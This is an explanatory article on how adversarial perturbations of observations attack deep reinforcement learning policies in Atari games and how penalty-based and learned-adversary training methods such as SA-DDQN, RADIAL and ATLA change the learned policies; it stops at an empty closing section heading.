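# How adversarial training changes the policy a deep reinforcement learning agent learns

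## What are vanilla and adversarial training of a policy?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. The network receives an observation, such as the screen of a video game, and outputs an action. The game returns a reward, and training adjusts the network to collect more reward over time. The learned rule, called the policy, maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions.

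Vanilla training is the standard way to train a policy. An attacker can often make a policy trained this way choose a bad action by changing the numbers in an observation by amounts too small to see, a weakness that is well documented. Adversarial training prepares the policy for such changes while it is learning, either by exposing it to them or by adding a penalty for being vulnerable to them.

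### States, actions and rewards in Pong

Pong is one of the Atari 2600 games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test suite for reinforcement learning. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the agent moves one of them, and the first side to reach 21 points wins, so the final score runs from -21 to 21. The state is the situation in the game at one moment. The agent sees it as pictures. In the set-up of Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, the input is the last four frames in grey, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, with every value between 0 and 1. That makes 28,224 numbers per decision. (A single frame would not show which way the ball is moving.)

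Winning a point gives a reward of +1 and losing one gives -1. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 50 steps from now counts as about 0.6 of a point won immediately.

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of this sum if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays its best afterwards. When the ball is heading for the bottom corner, "down" should have a higher Q-value than "up". The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, and the action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values.

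DDQN (Double Deep Q-Network) is the vanilla baseline in most Atari comparisons. It moves each Q-value towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. One copy of the network picks that next action and another estimates its value. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adjust the action probabilities directly, making actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, notes that value-based methods like DDQN generally do well when there is a short list of possible actions, while policy-based methods can also handle continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint.

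### How an attacker alters an observation

The attacker here changes only what the agent sees. The ball stays where it is, but the network receives slightly wrong numbers for it. (An opponent inside the game can also attack a policy, through its own moves; that is a different problem.)

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the change $\eta$ to each input value:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

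Every pixel may change, but none by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice of $\epsilon$ is 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why changes this small matter. Ordinary digital images use 8 bits per pixel and discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to such detail.

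Their fast gradient sign method makes the whole change in one step:

$$s_{\text{adv}} = s + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta, s, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $J$ is the loss of its output when the right answer is $y$. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it. A variant scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, so the pixels with the steepest gradients change most. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) gives this form.

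Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear function to explain why such small changes matter. If an output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the average weight has size $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. For the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shift is about $28m$, whereas moving a single typical input by 0.001 shifts the output by only $0.001m$. Random noise shifts the output far less because its effects mostly cancel out. Deep networks are close enough to linear over short distances that the one-step attack often works.

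Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$s^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(s^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta, s^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step has size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers on two small datasets, so applying the conjecture to policies is an extrapolation.

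Both of these attacks fix the budget and look for the most damage. The attack by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the question round and looks for the smallest change that works. Korkmaz restated it for Q-values:

$$\min_{\hat{s}} \|\hat{s} - s\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a Q(\hat{s},a) \neq \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

In words: find the altered observation $\hat{s}$ closest to the true one for which a different action has the highest Q-value. The constraint is awkward for a computer to handle directly, so Carlini and Wagner minimised a sum instead,

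$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(s+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $f$ drops to zero or below exactly when the attack succeeds. If the constant $c$ is too small, the search leaves the input almost alone and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds with a needlessly big change. They therefore looked for the smallest $c$ that works, with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 gradient steps in each.

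The minimal perturbation is the smallest one the search found, and a smaller one may exist. A stronger search can succeed where a weaker one fails. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on every image tested. Because a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, some adversarial training methods aim for a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the action in a given state.

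### The first attacks on vanilla policies

In 2017, Huang and colleagues applied the one-step attack from image classification to policies. They attacked policies trained with DQN (the predecessor of DDQN) and two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and A3C, on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were generally the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also lowered the score, though by less, so the attacker did not need access to the network under attack.

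A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255, and Huang and colleagues noted that the altered inputs become identical to the originals once converted to 8 bits. An attacker at that scale must therefore alter the network's input after any such rounding. The experiment was also small, with at most three policies for each pairing of game and algorithm and ten episodes per result. However, the basic finding has held up well. Kos and Song reported similar attacks at the same time, and *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a long line of attacks and defences that began with these two papers.

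### Training against the attack

For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss $L$ on image $x$ as large as possible. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers this worst-case loss instead of the loss on the clean image.

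The benefit of adversarial training comes mainly from using worst-case perturbations. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a vanilla network misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial images, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. Networks trained on two kinds of noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images.

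With policies, some researchers train the agent directly on observations that an adversary has perturbed, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes. Others add a penalty to the learning rule. SA-DDQN and RADIAL, the adversarial methods in most of the Atari comparisons, belong to this group. SA-DDQN comes from Zhang and colleagues' *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), which also has a version for PPO and one for DDPG, a method for continuous control. ("Robust reinforcement learning" can also mean robustness to uncertainty about how the environment itself behaves, which is a separate problem.)

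To see what adversarial training does to a policy, one wants two policies for the same game, with the same network architecture, that differ only in how they were trained. Korkmaz's 2021 comparison of DDQN with SA-DDQN at a budget of 1/255 is the basic pattern. A couple of things complicate it:

- Two vanilla policies for the same game can already differ, because each run starts from different random weights. Averaging over ten episodes, as Korkmaz did, evens out the luck of individual games, but it does not show how much a second training run would have changed the result.
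- Mądry and colleagues found that classifiers need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Giving both policies the same network is the natural control, but the adversarially trained one may be short of capacity, and some of its oddities could come from that.

### Why a policy is not an image classifier

An attack on an image classifier can use the image's label as the $y$ in the cost function, but a frame of Pong has no label giving the correct action. Huang and colleagues therefore used the policy's own top action as $y$, assuming that the policy plays well. For DQN, they also had to convert the Q-values into probabilities, because a policy that always outputs the top action has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

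The missing label also makes an attack's success harder to define. Fooling a classifier that had the right answer always produces an error, but changing a policy's action may do no harm, for instance when the ball is travelling away from the agent's paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) makes this point and concludes that the final reward is the only objective measure of how a policy performs. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) Showing that an attack changed the policy's action therefore does not show that it lowered the score.

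Mistakes can also build up. An altered photograph has no effect on the next photograph, but an altered observation leads to an action, and the action determines the next state:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \pi(s_t + \eta_t, a), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t).$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses an action based on the altered observation, while the transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ applies that action to the true state. A paddle that moves the wrong way for several frames in a row can end up too far from the ball to recover, even if each move alone would have been harmless. A good policy may correct a single wrong move in the next frame, so the damage depends on the game and on timing.

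Finally, a classifier trains on a fixed dataset, whereas an agent gathers its own data by playing. Huang and colleagues pointed out that even the random starting weights affect which states and actions come up during training. Adversarial training changes how the agent plays, and therefore which states it learns from. Two finished policies may differ because of the penalty itself or because of this difference in experience, and comparing only the finished policies cannot separate the two causes.

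### Non-robust features

One influential explanation of adversarial examples is that the network has learned something real. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, considered images $x$ with labels $y$ of +1 or -1 and defined a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

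$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label normal images, but a tiny change to an image can make the feature point to the wrong label.

To test whether networks rely on non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed ordinary photographs until a standard classifier assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still did well on normal, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must have carried information that generalises. In a companion experiment, they kept mainly the features that an adversarially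 trained network uses, and standard training on the resulting images produced a fairly robust classifier. On this account, adversarial training works by discouraging the network from using non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this covers every case, and they cited adversarial examples built without such features.

The definition of non-robust features requires a correct label, which a policy does not have. Korkmaz infers non-robust features in Atari policies from perturbations that push many different states towards the same action. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect and weaker than the relabelling experiment.

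### The normalised drop

Scores differ widely between games, so raw losses are hard to compare. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, divides the score lost under a disturbance by the most that could be lost:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{min}}}.$$

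The clean score is what the agent gets with unaltered observations, and the minimum is the lowest possible score in the game. Suppose a Pong agent normally wins 21 to 0, for a score of 21, but averages -20.8 under attack. Its score has dropped by 21 - (-20.8) = 41.8 points out of a possible 21 - (-21) = 42, so the normalised drop is 41.8/42 = 0.995. Korkmaz reports the same value for the Carlini–Wagner attack on a vanilla Pong policy. If the agent instead averaged 0 under attack, which means an even game, the normalised drop would be 0.5.

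The measure doesn't show how good the agent was to begin with. An agent that falls from 21 to -21 and one that falls from 5 to -21 both get a drop of 1.0, although the first lost 42 points and the second 26. Adversarial training can lower the clean score, so the clean scores need to be reported with the drops. Drops from Korkmaz's 2022 paper and the 2023 paper are also only roughly comparable, because the 2022 paper's minimum is the score an agent gets by choosing the worst possible action in every state, which may differ from the 2023 paper's fixed minimum.

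## What does adversarial training add to the learning rule?

SA-DDQN, SA-PPO and RADIAL keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty that grows when a small perturbation could change the policy's action. ATLA and PA-ATLA instead change the agent's experience by having a second learner attack it while it trains. WocaR-RL and Advis estimate how much reward the agent would collect under attack and train it to collect more. All of these methods use the same formal description of the attacker.

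### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, started from an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, rewards $R$, a transition rule $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. They added one item, $B$:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, B, R, p, \gamma).$$

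The set $B(s)$ contains the observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one of them, so $\nu(s) \in B(s)$. In the Atari experiments, $B(s)$ contains every image within the perturbation budget of the true one. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with an error in its GPS reading. The car plans a route from the wrong location and may hit a wall, because the error changes the reading but not the car's position.

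They also assumed that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state and follows a fixed rule. Most gradient attacks fit this assumption, since the same frame and the same frozen network give the same perturbation. An attacker that also uses earlier frames does not fit it.

For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest such attacker satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big].$$

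The altered observation $\hat{s}$ appears only inside the policy, while the transition and the reward use the true state. Because $\tilde{V}(s')$ includes all later attacks, the strongest attacker may do less damage now to do more later. Repeatedly applying the equation converges to the policy's worst-case value.

Finding the best policy against such an attacker is much harder (a policy that is best in every state may not even exist). Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for something simpler to train on, and proved a bound:

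$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no action has positive probability in both. Perturbations that barely change the action probabilities can barely change the value, which is the argument for penalising changes in these probabilities during training.

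The bound is very loose, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards no larger than 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. The discounted sum of rewards then lies between -100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200, and the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01 in every state. A DDQN policy always takes its top action, so its distance is either 0 or 1, and a single state in which the action can flip makes the bound useless. The theorem is better read as a motivation for the penalty than as a guarantee about the trained policy.

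### The SA-DDQN loss, term by term

Zhang and colleagues call their value-based method SA-DQN, and they built it on Double DQN. For a batch of $N$ remembered steps, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_i \text{Huber}\big(y_i - Q_\theta(s_i, a_i)\big) + \kappa \sum_i P(s_i)\Big],$$

with the penalty

$$P(s) = \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \; \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q_\theta(\hat{s}, a) - Q_\theta(\hat{s}, a^*)\big], \; -c\Big\}.$$

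- The Huber term is the ordinary DDQN loss. It measures how far the Q-value of the action the agent actually took, $a_i$, is from its target $y_i$ (squared for small errors, linear for large ones).
- $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value on the clean observation. It stands in for the correct label that a policy doesn't have.
- The difference in square brackets is how far another action is ahead of $a^*$ on the altered observation. A positive difference means that the attack succeeds.
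- The two inner maxima pick out the worst allowed perturbation and the strongest rival under it.
- The constant $-c$ is a floor. Once $a^*$ leads by more than $c$ even in the worst case, the penalty stops changing.
- $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues chose it from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

Suppose "left" is the top action on the clean observation, "right" is its strongest rival, and $c = 1$. The penalty then depends on the two Q-values under the worst perturbation:

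| Left | Right | Right minus left | Penalty | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Raises left, lowers right |
| 5.0 | 4.6 | -0.4 | -0.4 | Raises left, lowers right |
| 5.8 | 4.4 | -1.4 | -1.0 | None |

With left at 4.7 and right at 4.9, the attack works. With left at 5.0 and right at 4.6 it already fails, but training keeps widening the lead until it reaches the margin. (A negative penalty is harmless, since only its gradient affects the weights.)

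This makes the action gap a training target. The clean observation is in $B(s)$, so the clean action gap is at least as large as the worst-case lead. Wherever the penalty has reached its floor, the clean action gap is at least $c$.

The remaining actions don't enter the penalty. If "stay" and "fire" have Q-values of 3.0 and 1.0 under the same perturbation, swapping them leaves the penalty at 0.2. Their order depends on the ordinary loss, which corrects an action's Q-value only on steps where the agent took that action. Late in training the agent takes its rejected actions rarely, mostly as random exploration. (The penalty can still move them a little, because all the Q-values share most of the network's weights.)

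A rough calculation suggests that even a penalty weight of $\kappa = 0.01$ can matter. If each Q-value is a free number and the penalty is active in every state, then for a small error $e$ the gradient of the Huber term is $e$ and that of the penalty is $\kappa$. The agent takes the top action almost every time, so that action's Q-value settles about 0.01 above its target. The target includes the next state's Q-value, which is also too high, and over many steps the errors add up to $\kappa/(1-\gamma) = 1$. The rival action's Q-value gets fewer corrections. If the agent takes that action on one visit in 50, its Q-value settles $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$ below its target, which makes the action gap about half a point too wide. Shared weights will change these numbers in a real network, but the top values should still be too high and the gaps too wide.

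*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides a little evidence for the inflation. It compared SA-DDQN's Q-values with the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, and found the Q-values consistently too high. The comparison covered only one episode of one game, Freeway, and the paper was presenting a rival method. Its explanation is plausible, however. It gives SA-DDQN's margin as 1, and many real action gaps are far smaller. In Freeway, the agent earns a point for each road crossing. If the next point is 50 steps away, it is worth $0.99^{50} = 0.605$, and wasting one step lowers that to 0.599. The true gap is 0.006, so a margin of 1 is more than 160 times too large.

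### Finding the worst perturbation during training

Nobody can compute the penalty exactly for a network of this size, because it contains a maximum over every allowed image. Zhang and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first runs projected gradient descent on each sampled state and uses the perturbation it finds. A stronger attack might find a worse one, so this underestimates the penalty. The second, convex relaxation, replaces the network's non-linear units with simpler outer limits and calculates an upper bound on $Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)$ over every allowed $\hat{s}$. This overestimates the penalty, but the true worst case can't exceed the bound, so lowering the bound limits the worst case too. If the bound is zero or less for every rival action, it also certifies that no allowed perturbation of that state can make a rival score higher than $a^*$.

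Both versions take much longer to train than vanilla DDQN. On one graphics card, Zhang and colleagues needed roughly 15 hours per game for vanilla DDQN, 40 for the gradient version and 50 for the relaxation. All three ran for 6 million steps. SA-DDQN trained as vanilla DDQN, without the penalty, for the first 1.5 million steps. Zhang and colleagues then raised $\epsilon$ gradually from 0 to the full budget of 1/255 over 4 million steps and held it there for the last 500,000.

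### RADIAL and interval bound propagation

RADIAL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, gets its limits from interval bound propagation, a technique that takes less computation. It passes a lower and an upper limit for each input through the network, layer by layer, instead of a single number.

Take a single neuron with two inputs, which computes $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$ and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, the output is 0.2. Now allow each input to move by 0.1. The first lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The largest $z$ combines the high end of $x_1$ with the low end of $x_2$, because the weight on $x_2$ is negative:

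$$z_{\max} = 2(0.6) - 3(0.2) + 0.1 = 0.7, \qquad z_{\min} = 2(0.4) - 3(0.4) + 0.1 = -0.3.$$

Setting negative values to zero leaves an output between 0 and 0.7. This becomes the input range for the next layer, and the calculation repeats layer by layer up to the Q-values.

The limits always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy $x_1$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from -0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't account for the two neurons moving together. This extra width builds up over the layers. Zhang and colleagues judged plain interval bounds too inaccurate and used a tighter, slower method. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DDQN with plain interval bounds, it still learned Pong but failed completely on BankHeist.

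RADIAL's own penalty copes better with the loose limits. For a step in which the agent took action $a$, it adds up a term for each other action $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y) \cdot \text{Ovl}(s,y)\Big],$$

$$Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y) = \max\big(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big), \qquad \text{Ovl}(s,y) = \max\big(0,\, \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big).$$

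$\overline{Q}$ is an upper bound and $\underline{Q}$ is a lower bound. The overlap is positive when the upper bound for $y$ comes too close to the lower bound for $a$, and $Q_{\text{diff}}$ weights it by how bad the mistake would be. Training treats that weight as a constant. The total loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss, with a weight of 0.8 on the ordinary loss for the Atari agents.

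Suppose the agent takes "left", which has a Q-value of 5.0 and limits of 4.5 and 5.5. "Right" has a Q-value of 4.6 and an upper limit of 5.1. The weight is 0.4, the overlap is $5.1 - 4.5 + 0.2 = 0.8$, and the contribution is 0.32. If right's Q-value were 4.99 and its upper limit 5.5, the overlap would rise to about 1.0, but the weight would fall to 0.01 and the contribution to about 0.01. RADIAL largely ignores near-ties, on the reasoning that swapping two equally good actions does no harm. SA-DDQN instead pushes the Q-values of near-tied actions apart.

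The margin differs as well. Write $r_a$ for the distance from left's Q-value down to its lower limit, and $r_y$ for the distance from right's Q-value up to its upper limit. RADIAL's overlap is zero exactly when

$$r_a + r_y \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big].$$

The margin is half of the action gap, whatever the gap's size, so the uncertainty may take up at most the other half. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the margin to three quarters of the gap, leaving only a quarter for the uncertainty, the RoadRunner agent's clean score fell from 44,495 to 4,870.

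Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that RADIAL, unlike SA-DDQN, does not bias the Q-values. That seems a little too strong. A network can satisfy the inequality by narrowing the limits or by widening the gap, and the gradient pushes toward both while any overlap remains. RADIAL therefore still puts some pressure on the gap, though less than SA-DDQN does, especially for near-ties.

RADIAL also affects more of the action ranking, because it compares the action taken with every worse action, and the agent may take a poor action during exploration. If it takes the third-best action, for example, the penalty acts on the gap between the third and the fourth. If it takes the lowest-valued action, the penalty is zero.

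Oikarinen and colleagues made their Atari agents by training Zhang and colleagues' finished vanilla DDQN models for another 4.5 million steps with the RADIAL loss. This matters when comparing the RADIAL and vanilla policies, because any similarity between them may partly be inherited, and the RADIAL policy has had more training.

The original papers are a better source for both losses than Korkmaz, whose comparisons supply much of the evidence on the resulting policies. Korkmaz prints the SA-DDQN loss without the weight $\kappa$, and RADIAL's $Q_{\text{diff}}$ with its sign reversed. With the reversed sign, every action worse than the one taken gets a weight of zero, so the penalty would disappear whenever the agent took its top action. These errors don't show that the policies were trained with the wrong loss, but predictions based on the printed formulas would be wrong.

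### Policies that output probabilities

A PPO policy for a robot's joint outputs a bell curve over possible forces, so there is no top action to protect and no rival to hold down. SA-PPO penalises the change in the whole distribution instead:

$$P(s) = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big).$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how much two distributions differ. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it is easier to compute than total variation distance and sets an upper limit on it. If the spread of the curve is the same for every state, as they assumed, the divergence for one joint reduces to

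$$\frac{\big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average force and $\sigma$ the spread. If a perturbation moves the average from 0.2 to 0.5 and the spread is 0.5, the penalty is 0.18. With a spread of 0.1 it is 4.5, because the same shift now leads to clearly different behaviour.

A gradient search for this maximum has no direction to follow at the clean observation, because the divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, and so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to each gradient step or used convex relaxation again. Their DDPG version is much the same, but its penalty is the distance between the clean and the perturbed action.

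RADIAL's version for PPO takes into account whether a change of action is harmful, which SA-PPO's penalty does not. Oikarinen and colleagues replace the probability of an action that turned out better than expected with the lowest value that any allowed perturbation could produce, and the probability of one that turned out worse with the highest. They then compute the ordinary PPO loss with these worst-case probabilities.

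### Training against a learned attacker

The penalties described so far depend only on the current state. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limitation with an agent that must cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog a small error on it is fatal. A penalty on changes of action can make the agent walk more steadily on the narrow bridge, but it gives the agent no reason to take the wide one.

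ATLA (Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries) does give it a reason. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced the method, in which the attacker is a second reinforcement learning agent:

1. Freeze the agent. The attacker sees the true state, outputs an altered observation within the budget, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. It learns from many episodes.
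2. Freeze the attacker. The agent plays with the altered observations and learns from the reward in the ordinary way.
3. Repeat.

An agent that keeps falling off the narrow bridge in step 2 will learn to go round, since its training now includes the consequences of each mistake. Training requires roughly twice as much play, because both learners need fresh episodes. The data also become outdated quickly, because the attacker learns to exploit one particular agent, which then changes. For this reason, Nakanishi and colleagues describe ATLA as limited to algorithms that learn from current play, such as PPO.

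ATLA's attacker has to output a whole observation. That is manageable for a robot with a few dozen sensor readings, but an Atari frame has thousands of pixels. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), PA-ATLA reduces this problem by having the attacker output only a target action for the agent. A one-step gradient attack then searches for a perturbation that pushes the agent towards that action. In Pong, the attacker would learn to choose among a few paddle moves instead of setting every pixel.

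### Estimating the damage without a second player

WocaR-RL drops the attacker and trains an additional network, $\underline{Q}$, to estimate the reward the agent would collect under attack. Andam and colleagues give its training target as

$$y_t = R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}(s_{t+1}, \hat{a}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)$ is the set of actions that some allowed perturbation could make the agent take. Suppose that three actions in the next state have worst-case values of 3, 1 and -5. If bounds on the network show that an attacker can induce only the actions worth 3 and 1, the target uses 1. If the attacker can also induce the action worth -5, the target uses -5, and the state leading there becomes much less attractive.

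WocaR-RL trains the policy to prefer actions with high worst-case values. It also keeps an SA-PPO-style penalty on how much the policy changes when observations are perturbed, but multiplies it by the difference between the state's ordinary value and the worst-case value of its worst action. The penalty for the same change is therefore larger where a bad action could do serious harm, such as on a narrow bridge, than where it would matter little, such as in an open field.

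Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker by using one value function for both the agent and the attacker. This works because the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so for a fixed agent, the attacker's value function is the agent's worst-case value function with the sign reversed. To make the calculation practical, they replace the hard limit on perturbations with a penalty for departing from random ones. The method can reuse old data, which ATLA cannot easily do.

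Advis, the method of Andam and colleagues, estimates the damage from ordinary episodes. It takes RADIAL's worst-case action probabilities and asks how likely each recorded episode would have been under them. The weight of an episode is a product over its steps,

$$\rho = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. If a good action had a probability of 0.5 and its worst-case probability is 0.4, the ratio is 0.8. If a bad action could rise from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. An episode with just these two steps gets a weight of 1.2. The weighted average of the episodes' rewards is the estimate of the return under attack. Andam and colleagues tried three ways to train on it: maximise the estimate, minimise its squared distance from the clean return, or penalise it only when it falls below the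 clean return.

Products of ratios are unstable. A hundred steps with a ratio of 0.8 give a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so the episode effectively drops out. To limit this instability, Andam and colleagues raise the budget gradually, use lower-variance estimators, and compute the weights over short windows instead of full episodes. The windows weaken the claim that Advis accounts for long-run harm, because the weights don't include harm beyond the window. The worst-case probabilities are also approximate. Advis picks them one action at a time, so they may not add up to 1, and the estimate may not be the return of any policy an attacker could produce.

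### What the methods cost

Andam and colleagues compare the methods on three points, and their assessment is as follows:

| Method | Extra play in the environment | Extra networks | Counts long-run harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalties | No | No | No |
| RADIAL | No | No | No |
| ATLA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA-ATLA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WocaR-RL | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advis | No | No | Yes |

The criteria suit the method Andam and colleagues proposed, and they omit computing time. SA-DDQN took more than three times as long as vanilla training for the same number of steps. RADIAL's loss needs no extra play, but the Atari agents got extra play through fine-tuning.

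Despite the "No" for long-run harm, a one-state penalty is enough to prevent it when the network can satisfy the penalty at every state. If no allowed perturbation can change any of the agent's actions, an attacker cannot harm the agent over any number of steps. The long-run methods have an advantage when the network can't satisfy the penalty everywhere, because some states will stay vulnerable and the agent would do well to avoid them.

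### What to expect of the learned policies

SA-DDQN should produce wide action gaps, even in states where the choice hardly matters. Its Q-values should be less reliable than its choices, because the top action's value is likely to be too high and the second-ranked action's too low. The penalty does not act directly on lower-ranked actions. RADIAL should distort the values less but remain open to attack in states where the top actions have nearly equal values. It could therefore look more fragile when judged by how many actions an attack changes than by its score under attack.

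An SA-PPO agent should respond more smoothly to its inputs, but it may become less responsive where a small difference in the observation calls for a different action. Neither SA-PPO nor SA-DDQN gives the agent a direct incentive to take safer routes, so any difference from a vanilla agent's routes is a side effect. ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR-RL and Advis are designed partly to change the agent's route, so findings about SA-DDQN policies may not apply to them.

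All of these losses cover only perturbations within the budget. Raising the contrast by a fifth moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.1, about 25 times the usual budget of 1/255. The losses don't determine whether adversarial training makes the policy more robust to such a change, less robust, or neither.

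## How much robustness does it give, and at what cost in score?

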